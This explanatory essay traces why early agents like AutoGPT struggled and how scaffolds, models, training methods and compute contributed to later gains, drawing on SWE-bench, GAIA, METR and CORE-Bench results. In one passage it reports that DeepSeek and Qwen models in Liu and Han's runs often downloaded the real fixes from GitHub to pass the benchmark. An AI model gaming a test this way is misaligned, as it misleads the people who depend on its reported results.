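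METR's own research supported him on that kind of task. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied METR's method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use. Time horizons were growing exponentially in those areas too, but from very different starting points. On tasks where an agent has to look at a screen and click, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because the models were bad at seeing what was on the screen. A programming agent can do nearly everything by typing, so it avoids this problem.

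Programming also lets an agent check easily whether it has succeeded. The same check can supply the reward that reinforcement learning needs, which makes programming easy to train for. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where this is harder, because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. When METR asked models to do some work like this, its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

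Even in programming, automatic tests can miss a lot. In 2025, METR had people review code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for open-source projects. The code passed the projects' tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was fit to merge without more work, often because of missing documentation or poor tests.

The 2026 evidence from real workplaces is mixed, and much of it still concerns AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

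Two months later OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which described where its agents' performance was still uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that without help the agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs a trained model. A 46% success rate implies a time horizon of about two or three hours on this work, far below the 27 hours in METR's tests.

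The gap looks worse for anyone who needs a dependable agent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the companies' internal figures with extrapolations from METR's chart. By one extrapolation, the best models of September 2026 should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 minutes and nine minutes. When he matched the models more closely, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

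Naam is right that benchmark results don't carry over to an office, and METR has long warned of this. But his figures depend heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. Some of the tasks people give agents at work may be impossible as described, an objection he addresses in an addendum. If more than one in five tasks of every length were impossible, no agent could reach 80%. The extrapolation also estimates time horizons from models' scores on a broader index of capability, rather than measuring them as METR does, which adds another source of error.

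In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capability, but none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Newport's complaint is therefore still partly valid a year later, though the standard is now much higher. AutoGPT struggled to find a soup recipe with a working link, whereas Epoch was comparing its successors with professional researchers. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on those with checkable answers.

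## How much of the improvement came from better scaffolds?

Better scaffolds account for some of the improvement, but on software tasks, where the evidence is strongest, better models account for most of it. In 2024 a Princeton team redesigned the commands that a GPT-4 model used to fix bugs, and the model's score on one benchmark rose from 11% to 18%. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93% on a similar benchmark, in a loop that had almost none of the Princeton team's additions.

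To separate the effects of the scaffold and the model, researchers can change either one while keeping the other fixed. The 2023 results on ALFWorld included both kinds of test, and putting GPT-3.5 in a better loop raised the win rate about as much as replacing it with GPT-4. Later tests cover harder work and much better models, and in many of them the scaffold is called a "harness".

### Redesigning the tools for GPT-4

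Most of these tests use SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, such as a bug, and has to change the code to solve it. Software checks the change by running the tests from the original fix. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that people screened for clear descriptions and fair tests.

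Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, started from the idea that software built for people doesn't suit language models. Programmers often work in a shell, a text window for typing commands. Some of its commands have dozens of options, a search can return pages of irrelevant lines, and a bad edit produces no warning. The team put GPT-4 Turbo in a loop much like ReAct's and gave it simpler tools and clearer feedback:

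- a file viewer that shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time
- an edit command that replaces a range of lines, shows the result and rejects changes with certain coding errors
- a search command that returns at most 50 results, and otherwise asks for a narrower search
- a history that reduces all but the last five results to one line each
- a message confirming that a command has worked when it produces no output

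That last message might have helped AutoGPT with the maths problems it failed because its code never printed an answer.

Without a loop, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of the Lite tasks. A search program picked out relevant files, and the model wrote its change in one attempt. A loop with an ordinary shell raised the score to 11.0%, and SWE-agent raised it to 18.0%, or 54 of the 300 tasks. Each solved task cost an average of $1.46 with the shell and $1.67 with SWE-agent. SWE-agent's gain of seven percentage points over the shell compares agents that both had a worked example in their prompts. Yang and colleagues also report a gain of 10.7 points, but over a shell agent without an example.

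Some tools mattered more than others. The score fell to 10.3% without the edit command, about the same as with the plain shell, and to 12.7% when the model was shown whole files. One version let the agent step through search results one at a time, as people do in a text editor. The agent tended to look at every result, which could use up its budget or its context window. That version scored 12.0%, lower than the 15.7% scored with no search tool at all.

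The scaffold was therefore part of what limited GPT-4 Turbo on this work, and a few months of careful design partly fixed that. But the design also needed a good enough model. Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder did poorly as agents, and Yang and colleagues considered Llama 3's 8,000-token context window too small for the job. The original GPT-4 had a window of about that size. GPT-4 Turbo had a much larger one but still failed 82% of the Lite tasks.

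More complex scaffolds weren't necessarily better. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) points to Agentless and AutoCodeRover, two 2024 systems that did well with fairly simple designs. They took the model through fixed stages of finding the faulty code, repairing it and checking the repair, so the model had less to plan.

### The same models in two scaffolds

The broadest comparison from 2025 is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues), which covers more than 21,000 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. It used two scaffolds on GAIA, the benchmark on which AutoGPT had scored 4.7%. One was Open Deep Research, Hugging Face's web research agent. The other was the team's own generalist agent. Like AutoGPT, it has one set of tools for every kind of task. Its tools include web search, a browser, file access and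 a terminal.

They ran some models at more than one level of reasoning effort. Nine combinations of model and effort have a GAIA score in both scaffolds:

| Model | Open Deep Research | Generalist agent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 35.8% | 64.2% | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.6% | 30.3% | 27.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0% | 56.4% | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4% | 32.7% | 13.3 |
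| o4-mini, low reasoning | 47.9% | 58.2% | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.5% | 36.4% | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24.9% | 30.3% | 5.4 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 55.8% | 54.5% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 49.7% | 0.6 |

Changing the scaffold moved the score by about 13 points on average, although GPT-4.1's scores were almost identical. Keeping the scaffold and switching between two of the nine rows moved the score by about 16 points on average. Among the models of early 2025, the choice of scaffold therefore mattered nearly as much on GAIA as the choice of model.

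Most of these scores come from single runs, so chance inflates both averages. Claude Opus 4's 30.3% also looks suspicious, because it scored 64.8% in the same scaffold with high reasoning switched on. Kapoor and colleagues often found bugs in scaffolds and benchmarks when they read their agents' logs, and a similar bug may explain this score.

Every score in the table is far above AutoGPT's, but the comparison is loose. AutoGPT's score covers all 466 GAIA questions, while these agents' scores cover only the 165 in the public set, which newer models may have seen in training. Even GPT-4.1, the closest by name to AutoGPT's GPT-4, came out two years later. Both the scaffold and the model had changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the rise from 4.7% to about 50%.

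The gaps could be even wider on programming. On a sample of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 22 in SWE-agent and one in the generalist agent. OpenAI's o3 solved 23 in SWE-agent and none in the generalist agent, at a cost of $586. OpenAI's models did particularly badly in the generalist agent, scoring at most 12%, while Claude models scored between 24% and 46%. Even in 2025, a general-purpose scaffold could keep a good model from solving tasks it was able to solve.

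An elaborate scaffold could also raise costs without improving results. Kapoor and colleagues found that o4-mini, answering directly without tools, solved 9.2% of SciCode's 65 scientific programming problems for $1.74. They found that o3 solved the same share with a scaffold that could run code and search Wikipedia, but this cost $111. GPT-4.1 did better without the tools, at 6.2% against 1.5%, though that is a difference of only three problems.

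### Simple loops with newer models

mini-SWE-agent is about as simple as a coding agent can be. Its developers include Kilian Lieret, a co-author of SWE-agent, but it has none of SWE-agent's special tools. The model can only run shell commands. The program doesn't shorten the history, so an attempt ends if the history outgrows the context window. It is nearly the same design as the plain shell loop that SWE-agent beat in 2024.

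*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested it against two full products, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. Both have long prompts and special tools for files and searching, and both shorten the history automatically. Liu and Han ran seven models in all three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. They also repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance.

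Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of 391 tasks in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Scores this high leave little room for a better scaffold to help, but the scaffolds also performed similarly on the 45 hardest tasks, which would each take a person at least an hour. Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of them in Claude Code, 38 in OpenCode and 37 in mini-SWE-agent. No scaffold was consistently best across all seven models. Changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as running the same scaffold again.

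Changing the model made a much bigger difference than changing the scaffold. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, solved an average of 14 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 37 for Opus 5.5.

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of SWE-bench Lite in a plain shell loop, and Opus 5.5 has since solved 93% of a large part of SWE-bench Verified in a similar one. The tasks differ, and the screening for Verified removed some that were unfair. Newer models may also have seen some of the fixes in training. Together, these differences don't come close to explaining the 82-point gap. Opus 5.5 couldn't look up the fixes during the test, because Liu and Han had cut off internet access after early runs in which 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub.

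Results on a newer benchmark are similar. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in an earlier test and blocked internet access. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, solved 97.5% of the remaining tasks in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, a tie within the margins of error. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 99.4% in Claude Code. Dan and colleagues also found that for models with downloadable weights, the choice of scaffold affected cost more than accuracy.

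METR's time horizons raise the same issue, because METR used different scaffolds for different models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in a basic ReAct loop. When METR resampled the data to allow for chance, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time. GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's Triframe, which has the model propose and rate several actions, then runs the highest-rated one.

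Both products were probably at some disadvantage because their developers built them for people who check in on the work, and in METR's tests they ran alone. GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. METR also tested the ordinary GPT-5 instead of the version trained for Codex, but doubted that the specialised version would more than double the time horizon. The best time horizon has grown roughly 300-fold since 2023, so even a doubling would explain little of that growth.

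### Both kinds of test together

| What changed | What stayed the same | Test | Scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scaffold:** plain shell → SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench Lite | 11.0% → 18.0% | Yang and colleagues |
| **Scaffold:** Open Deep Research → generalist | GPT-4.1 | GAIA, public questions | 50.3% → 49.7% | Kapoor and colleagues |
| **Scaffold:** Open Deep Research → generalist | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | GAIA, public questions | 35.8% → 64.2% | Kapoor and colleagues |
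| **Scaffold:** generalist → SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 2% → 44% | Kapoor and colleagues |
| **Scaffold:** mini-SWE-agent → Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | SWE-bench Verified, 391 tasks | 93.1% → 95.1% | Liu and Han |
| **Model:** Claude 3 Opus → GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-agent | SWE-bench Lite | 13.0% → 18.0% | Yang and colleagues |
| **Model:** Gemini 2.0 Flash → GPT-5 | Open Deep Research | GAIA, public questions | 19.4% → 62.8% | Kapoor and colleagues |
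| **Model:** Qwen3.6-35B-A3B → Claude Opus 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, 45 hardest tasks | 31% → 82% | Liu and Han |
| **Model:** Claude Haiku 5.5 → Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-Bench Pro V2, 51 hard tasks | 52.9% → 88.2% | Dan and colleagues |

The size of each change depends heavily on which two models or scaffolds are compared. Most of the model rows compare a weak model with a strong one from roughly the same period, and two similar models would differ much less. The table also mixes large tests with small ones. Liu and Han calculated that a test with 45 tasks detects a 12-point difference between scaffolds only about half the time.

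Liu and Han also cite a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, which compared scaffolds and models on the same set of tasks. Scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed. The scores came mostly from single runs, and a wider range is expected when comparing more models than scaffolds, but the result agrees with Liu and Han's own.

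### Where scaffolds still matter

On programming tasks, scaffolds seem to contribute less to the best models' performance than they used to. In 2024, SWE-agent solved 64% more tasks than a plain shell loop. In 2026, with Opus 5.5, Claude Code solved about 2% more than mini-SWE-agent. Another study that Liu and Han cite ran the same model in 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens as the early ones but did not score significantly higher.

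One likely reason is that newer models can do on their own what SWE-agent did for GPT-4 Turbo. A model that can detect its own bad edits benefits less from an edit command that rejects them.

Scaffolds still matter a lot when the model has a small context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited an agent's context window to 20,480 tokens and gave it 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With the full conversation in its history, the agent solved 43. Lewis then changed the scaffold to shorten older results as the window filled up and to respond when the agent repeated itself or stalled, and the same model solved 72. Three other models also improved with the same changes. AutoGPT had an even smaller context window and its agents often repeated themselves, so changes like these might have helped it.

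Some model and scaffold pairs also work badly together. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The model's replies were sometimes too long for the output limit, and OpenCode didn't let it continue them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. A developer who chose a scaffold based on one model's results could easily make the other model perform worse.

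Some of the larger gaps between scaffolds in other studies may have little to do with the scaffolds' design. Liu and Han describe a comparison of five scaffolds in which scores with one model varied by 27.4 points. One of those scaffolds scored 19.1% when minimally connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when fully connected.

The choice of scaffold can greatly affect cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one scaffold and 52.1% in another on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents working in a terminal. In the worse scaffold, it read 65 times as many tokens. A scaffold that wastes tokens can make an agent too expensive to use, even if the model is good enough to finish the job.

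### When the model and scaffold come as a pair

CORE-Bench provides the clearest recent case of a scaffold making a large difference. The benchmark gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper. The agent has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The hardest version has 45 papers.

The leaderboard's team had tested Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, a scaffold designed for this benchmark, and it scored 42%. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the team checked the result and confirmed a score of 78%, which rose to 95% after they corrected errors in the grading. But Claude Opus 4.1, an earlier model, had done slightly better in CORE-Agent. Before the corrections, the scores were:

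| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Switching from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code raises the score by 26.7 points. Changing only the model or only the scaffold lowers the score by 8.9 points, and then making the other change raises it by 35.6. All of the improvement therefore seems to come from whichever change is made second.

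The fall of 8.9 points represents only four papers and could be chance, but the rise of 35.6 points represents 16 papers and is much harder to dismiss. Neither the new model nor the new scaffold helped by itself, so the gain can't be divided into a percentage from each.

The team wasn't sure why the model and scaffold worked so well together. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have held back a stronger one. If the second explanation is right, testing a new model in an old scaffold could understate what the model can do.

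Other evidence shows that training can tie a model to a scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study of models fine-tuned on recordings of agents working in one scaffold. Those models lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another scaffold, while models without the extra training varied far less. *CORE-Bench is solved* points out that this gives companies like Anthropic an advantage over independent scaffold developers, who can't train the model to suit their product.

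It also complicates the good results in plain loops, because the agent loops that developers use in training are scaffolds too. If a model learns a skill from a good scaffold during training, it may keep that skill when someone later runs it in mini-SWE-agent. Anyone comparing the results would then credit the model alone for a skill that the earlier scaffold helped to teach. No test of the finished model can separate the model's contribution from that of the training scaffold. A developer would have to train the same model twice, in different scaffolds, and then test each version in both.

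### The missing test with GPT-4

None of these studies put a 2023 model and a 2026 model in the same scaffold on the same tasks. The obvious experiment is to run the original GPT-4 in a current scaffold and measure how much of the improvement the scaffold alone produces. This is probably no longer possible through OpenAI's public service.

OpenAI shut down GPT-4 in stages. According to its *Deprecations* page, `gpt-4-0314`, the version released in March 2023, was shut down on 26 March 2026, and the June 2023 version and the last GPT-4 Turbo were scheduled to follow on 23 October. The version of GPT-4 Turbo in the SWE-agent study appears under both dates. OpenAI's updated list from November no longer includes any version of GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the October ones went ahead. Reports that GPT-4 was shut down in October are therefore roughly right,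 but the version that AutoGPT's first users had was shut down in March.

OpenAI may provide dedicated access to a retired model in some cases, so a researcher could still run the test with the company's cooperation. But GPT-4's small context window would make the result hard to interpret. An attempt in mini-SWE-agent ends when the history outgrows the window, which would happen quickly on many programming tasks with a window of only 8,000 tokens. A scaffold that shortened the history would be fairer to GPT-4, but the newer model would need to run in it too.

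GPT-4.1 is the next best option, and OpenAI plans to remove it on 14 January 2027. Anyone with the files can keep running open models from 2023, but those were weaker than GPT-4. Testing an old scaffold with a new model is easier. AutoGPT's early releases are still on GitHub, so a programmer could connect one from April 2023 to a current model and give it the GAIA questions that AutoGPT failed, once with the 4,000-token limit and once with a higher one.

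## Why did some cheap ideas pay off at once while agent loops waited?

AutoGPT was one of many simple additions to language models in the early 2020s, and several of the others worked straight away. People got better answers from existing models by showing them solved examples, asking them to reason in writing, choosing the most common of several answers, or giving them a calculator. These techniques mostly needed the model to get one answer right. An agent loop on an open-ended task needed the model to make dozens of good decisions in a row, usually with no reliable check on any of them.

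This explains a lot, but some cases don't fit. Some of the techniques that seemed to work at once did little for smaller models, and one agent loop from 2023 did very well on short coding problems.

### How the techniques compare

*Few-shot prompting* means putting a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question. *Chain-of-thought prompting* means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In *majority voting*, the model answers the same question many times and the software submits the most common answer. Toolformer, an early example of simple tool use, is a fairly small language model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools.

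| Technique | What the model has to do | Correct steps in a row | Check on the result | When it helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Follow the pattern in the examples | One answer | None | 2020, with GPT-3 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Write a short piece of reasoning and use it | A handful, within one reply | None | 2022, with large models |
| Majority voting | Give the right answer more often than any single wrong one | One answer, many times over | Agreement between answers | 2022 |
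| Simple tool use (Toolformer) | Call the right tool and use what it returns | Two or three | The tool does the hardest part | 2023, after light fine-tuning |
| Agent loop on short coding problems | Write a function and fix it when tests fail | A few | Tests | 2023 |
| Agent loop on open tasks (AutoGPT) | Plan, choose tools, notice mistakes and know when to stop | Often dozens | Usually none | From about 2024, with newer models |

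The step counts are rough, but the difference between a handful and several dozen matters a great deal when small error rates compound.

In December 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain of many such techniques. A gain of 5 means that a model without the technique would need five times as much training compute to do equally well.

| Technique | A large gain | A smaller gain | Running cost, compared with a plain answer |
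|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Above 26, on a set of language tests | About 2, on two other tests | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Above 9, on many tests | 1.2 to 2, with other models | About 10 times |
| Majority voting, plus fine-tuning on scientific text | Above 2,000, in maths | Above 6, in science | At least 64 times in maths, 16 in science |
| Toolformer | Above 20, on facts, maths and dates | None, in translation | About the same |
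| LATS, an agent loop | Above 10, on short coding problems | No firm estimate | About 80 times |

These figures vary too much between tests for any of them to be taken as a technique's general value. The chain-of-thought estimate came from Google's PaLM models. Asking the 62-billion-parameter version to reason in writing improved its results more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version, which took about nine times as much compute to train. But the larger version had too little training for its size, which made using a bigger model look less effective than it should have. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with Anthropic models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight tests. On the eighth, the figure was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

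The gain from majority voting is even harder to isolate, because the estimates combine it with fine-tuning. On school maths problems, fine-tuning alone gave a gain of about 5, and adding the vote raised it to 6. On problems from university science courses, adding the vote raised the gain from 67 to 2,400. Davidson and colleagues themselves thought some of these estimates were implausibly high.

Still, the gain from the agent loop was no smaller than the gain from chain of thought. Agent loops could be useful without better models, at least on the right kind of problem.

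### What LATS had that AutoGPT lacked

LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) has a model write several candidate solutions, runs tests on them, has the model reflect on what failed, and continues from the most promising attempts. Its developers tested it on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions. With up to five candidates at each of eight levels and two model calls per candidate, the search takes up to 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 calls.

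GPT-3.5 in this loop beat GPT-4 given ordinary few-shot prompts. OpenAI never published the training figures, but by common estimates GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. If so, the loop helped GPT-3.5 more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. AutoGPT, which ran on GPT-4, correctly answered about two more of GAIA's 466 questions than GPT-4 did alone.

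Both programs called a model dozens of times, but the calls did different jobs. Many of the calls in LATS produced alternatives, and only one of them had to work. AutoGPT's calls were mostly steps in a sequence, and a mistake in any of them could ruin the rest. If each call has a 50% chance of success, and the calls are independent, the two arrangements give:

- five alternatives, with a test that picks out a correct one: 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%
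- five steps that must all succeed: 0.5⁵ = 3%

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem once will often misunderstand it again. The program also needs a test, because without one it has no good way to choose among the five functions. Some of the gain may not need a tree search, because retrying until the tests pass uses the same information.

Calculating a compute-equivalent gain requires knowing how well a larger model would do without the technique, which is another reason the best estimate for an agent comes from HumanEval. A model on its own can write a function, but it can't browse a website or save a file, however large it is. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for most agents. Nearly all the tasks people wanted AutoGPT to do were ones their method couldn't measure, and the figure of 10 comes from a kind of task that suits agents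 unusually well.

### Four possible conditions for an immediate gain

The comparison suggests that a cheap technique will help at once if:

- the model already has the skill
- few steps depend on each other
- errors are cheap to detect
- the output stays close to the model's training data

AutoGPT did badly on most of these conditions when given an open-ended task. But it is easy to find conditions that fit a failure after it has happened, and each of these has at least one counterexample.

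Chain-of-thought and few-shot prompting also depended on better models, but they look like instant successes because large enough models already existed when researchers published them. AutoGPT was unusual in becoming famous before it worked. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting usually grows with the size of the model, and Davidson and colleagues cite it as a technique that becomes effective only in sufficiently large ones. Short tasks and familiar output aren't enough to make it work in small models, even though its reasoning takes only a few steps and looks like the worked solutions in any textbook. With few-shot prompting, the smaller versions of GPT-3 didn't benefit much from examples.

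An idea that depends on a skill the model lacks doesn't have to wait long if developers can teach the skill with little extra training. WebGPT, a 2021 version of GPT-3, learned from about 6,200 human demonstrations to answer questions using a web browser. The fine-tuning took roughly 0.01% as much compute as the original training. Using eight times as many demonstrations improved the answers more than increasing the model from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. Teaching the skills AutoGPT needed was harder, because nobody could collect demonstrations for every goal a user might type. Even Toolformer's simple tools were hard for the smallest models to learn to use.

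Voyager is the best evidence that GPT-4 could complete long tasks in 2023 if the scaffold let it keep each finished piece and build on it. Voyager was a GPT-4 agent that played Minecraft, a game in which making a good tool depends on a long series of earlier steps. With the same number of actions, it collected more kinds of item than agents based on AutoGPT and Reflexion. It had a steady supply of tasks suited to its current abilities. It wrote a small program for each new skill, saved it in a library, and built harder skills out of easier ones.

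Majority voting worked without any means of detecting errors. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote over many attempts will almost always choose the right answer. But if half the attempts give the same wrong answer, the vote will almost always choose that one. Voting therefore depends on the model's mistakes varying between attempts. It also needs answers short enough to compare, which rules out most of what AutoGPT's users asked for.

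Making errors obvious was not enough either, because a model also has to be able to recover from them. In ALFWorld, the household game, an invalid move produced an error message, but GPT-3.5 in AutoGPT's loop still lost more than nine games in ten.

But checks can help a lot. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, a small model learned to solve programming puzzles from a larger model's solutions. Its success rate rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when it learned from unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% when software had first verified them, more than twice the improvement.

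Closeness to the training data is the weakest of the four conditions. BabyAGI got very little done, even though it produced to-do lists and short paragraphs, which are common on the web. Toolformer had to write its tool calls in a special format, but it learned the format with a little fine-tuning. Familiar output is probably useful mainly as a rough sign that the model has the skill.

These exceptions fit a simpler rule fairly well. An easy-to-build technique helps at once when the model can get from one reliable check to the next within a reasonable number of tries. LATS had to produce one short function between checks, and Voyager one skill. Few-shot prompting had no check, but the model only had to give a single answer. An AutoGPT user with an open goal might have had no reliable check before the end, in which case the model had to complete the entire task without going wrong. Developers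 can address this with a model that gets more done between checks or a scaffold that checks more often.

This rule is based on a handful of cases, so those cases can't confirm it. It would need testing on techniques that nobody had in mind when they came up with it.

### Did the loops wait for compute or for ideas?

Agent loops were of little use until companies with enormous numbers of chips had trained better models. But ideas matter as well as compute, because a company can also improve a model by training it differently, and much of the progress after GPT-4 seems to have come that way.

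Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than about three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). One of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon about 12 times as long as GPT-4's. Tripling the compute probably wouldn't produce that increase by itself.

GPT-4.5 comes closest to testing the effect of compute alone. OpenAI used far more compute to pretrain it than for any later stage of training. METR found that it could complete longer tasks than GPT-4o but shorter ones than o1, a reasoning model with much less pretraining. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI had considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. GPT-5 then did better than GPT-4.5 at coding, probably with less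 training compute.

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning on written reasoning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining to match o1 on a test of advanced science questions, while the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute. Across several models and tests, the gain was equivalent to around 10 times as much pretraining, but individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100. The gain tended to be larger in maths, where software can check the answers, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement.

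For Anthropic's models, the training and the extra writing before each answer contributed about equally to the gain. Chain-of-thought prompting began as a line in a prompt and became far more useful once developers trained models to do it well. Agent loops later became more useful in much the same way.

According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, though Epoch AI thought o3 might have come from GPT-4.1. If SemiAnalysis is right, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024 already had enough pretraining to support GPT-5's time horizon of more than two hours, and OpenAI needed another 15 months to work out how to train it further.

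That work took a lot of compute too. GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. By one estimate, companies were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, so compute may explain more of the rise from two hours to 27 than it does of the earlier progress.

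New training methods can also depend on scale, so even an essential one may have to wait for more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that reasoning training, for example, would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

### Ideas that pay only at scale

Some improvements to pretraining follow the same pattern. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gave a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added a factor of 3.7.

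They could account for a total gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023. Gains of this kind multiply, so they compared the logarithms:

log(1,309) / log(3,360) = 88%

The figure of 1,309 is the combined effect of the two large changes. Most of the other changes tested each saved less than half the compute, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the transformer's, predicted a factor of 21.7 on small models, but using everything together gave only 7.9. Anyone adding up the benefits of several techniques could easily overestimate the total in the same way.

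The experiment used very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and its results were extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute, which Epoch AI calls heroic. It also left out reinforcement learning and scaffolds, so it offers only an analogy for AutoGPT. But Gundlach and colleagues conclude that an idea that will matter a great deal on a large system can look unimportant, or even harmful, on a small one, and this conclusion applies to AutoGPT too.

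In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues separated "compute-dependent" techniques, which help mainly at large scale, from "compute-independent" ones. They tested some of each on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.52 on the smaller model, meaning it nearly doubled the compute needed. On the larger model the gain was 0.96. The gain from another compute-dependent technique rose from 0.67 to 0.93.

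Both figures moved in the expected direction, but neither technique beat the ordinary model at either size. The penalty shrank on the larger model, but the eventual benefit is a forecast. The compute-independent techniques also helped less on the larger model, where three of them together had a gain of 1.8, compared with 3.5 on the smaller one. Sanderson and colleagues reasonably conclude that AI would keep improving even if compute stopped growing, but their results suggest that some of those improvements might be worth less in large models.

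Other researchers give ideas more credit, or explain the pattern differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithms have favoured large scale, but suggests this may be because compute was growing. Researchers who expected bigger training runs had good reason to look for methods that suited them. If compute had been fixed, they might have found more methods that worked without bigger runs.

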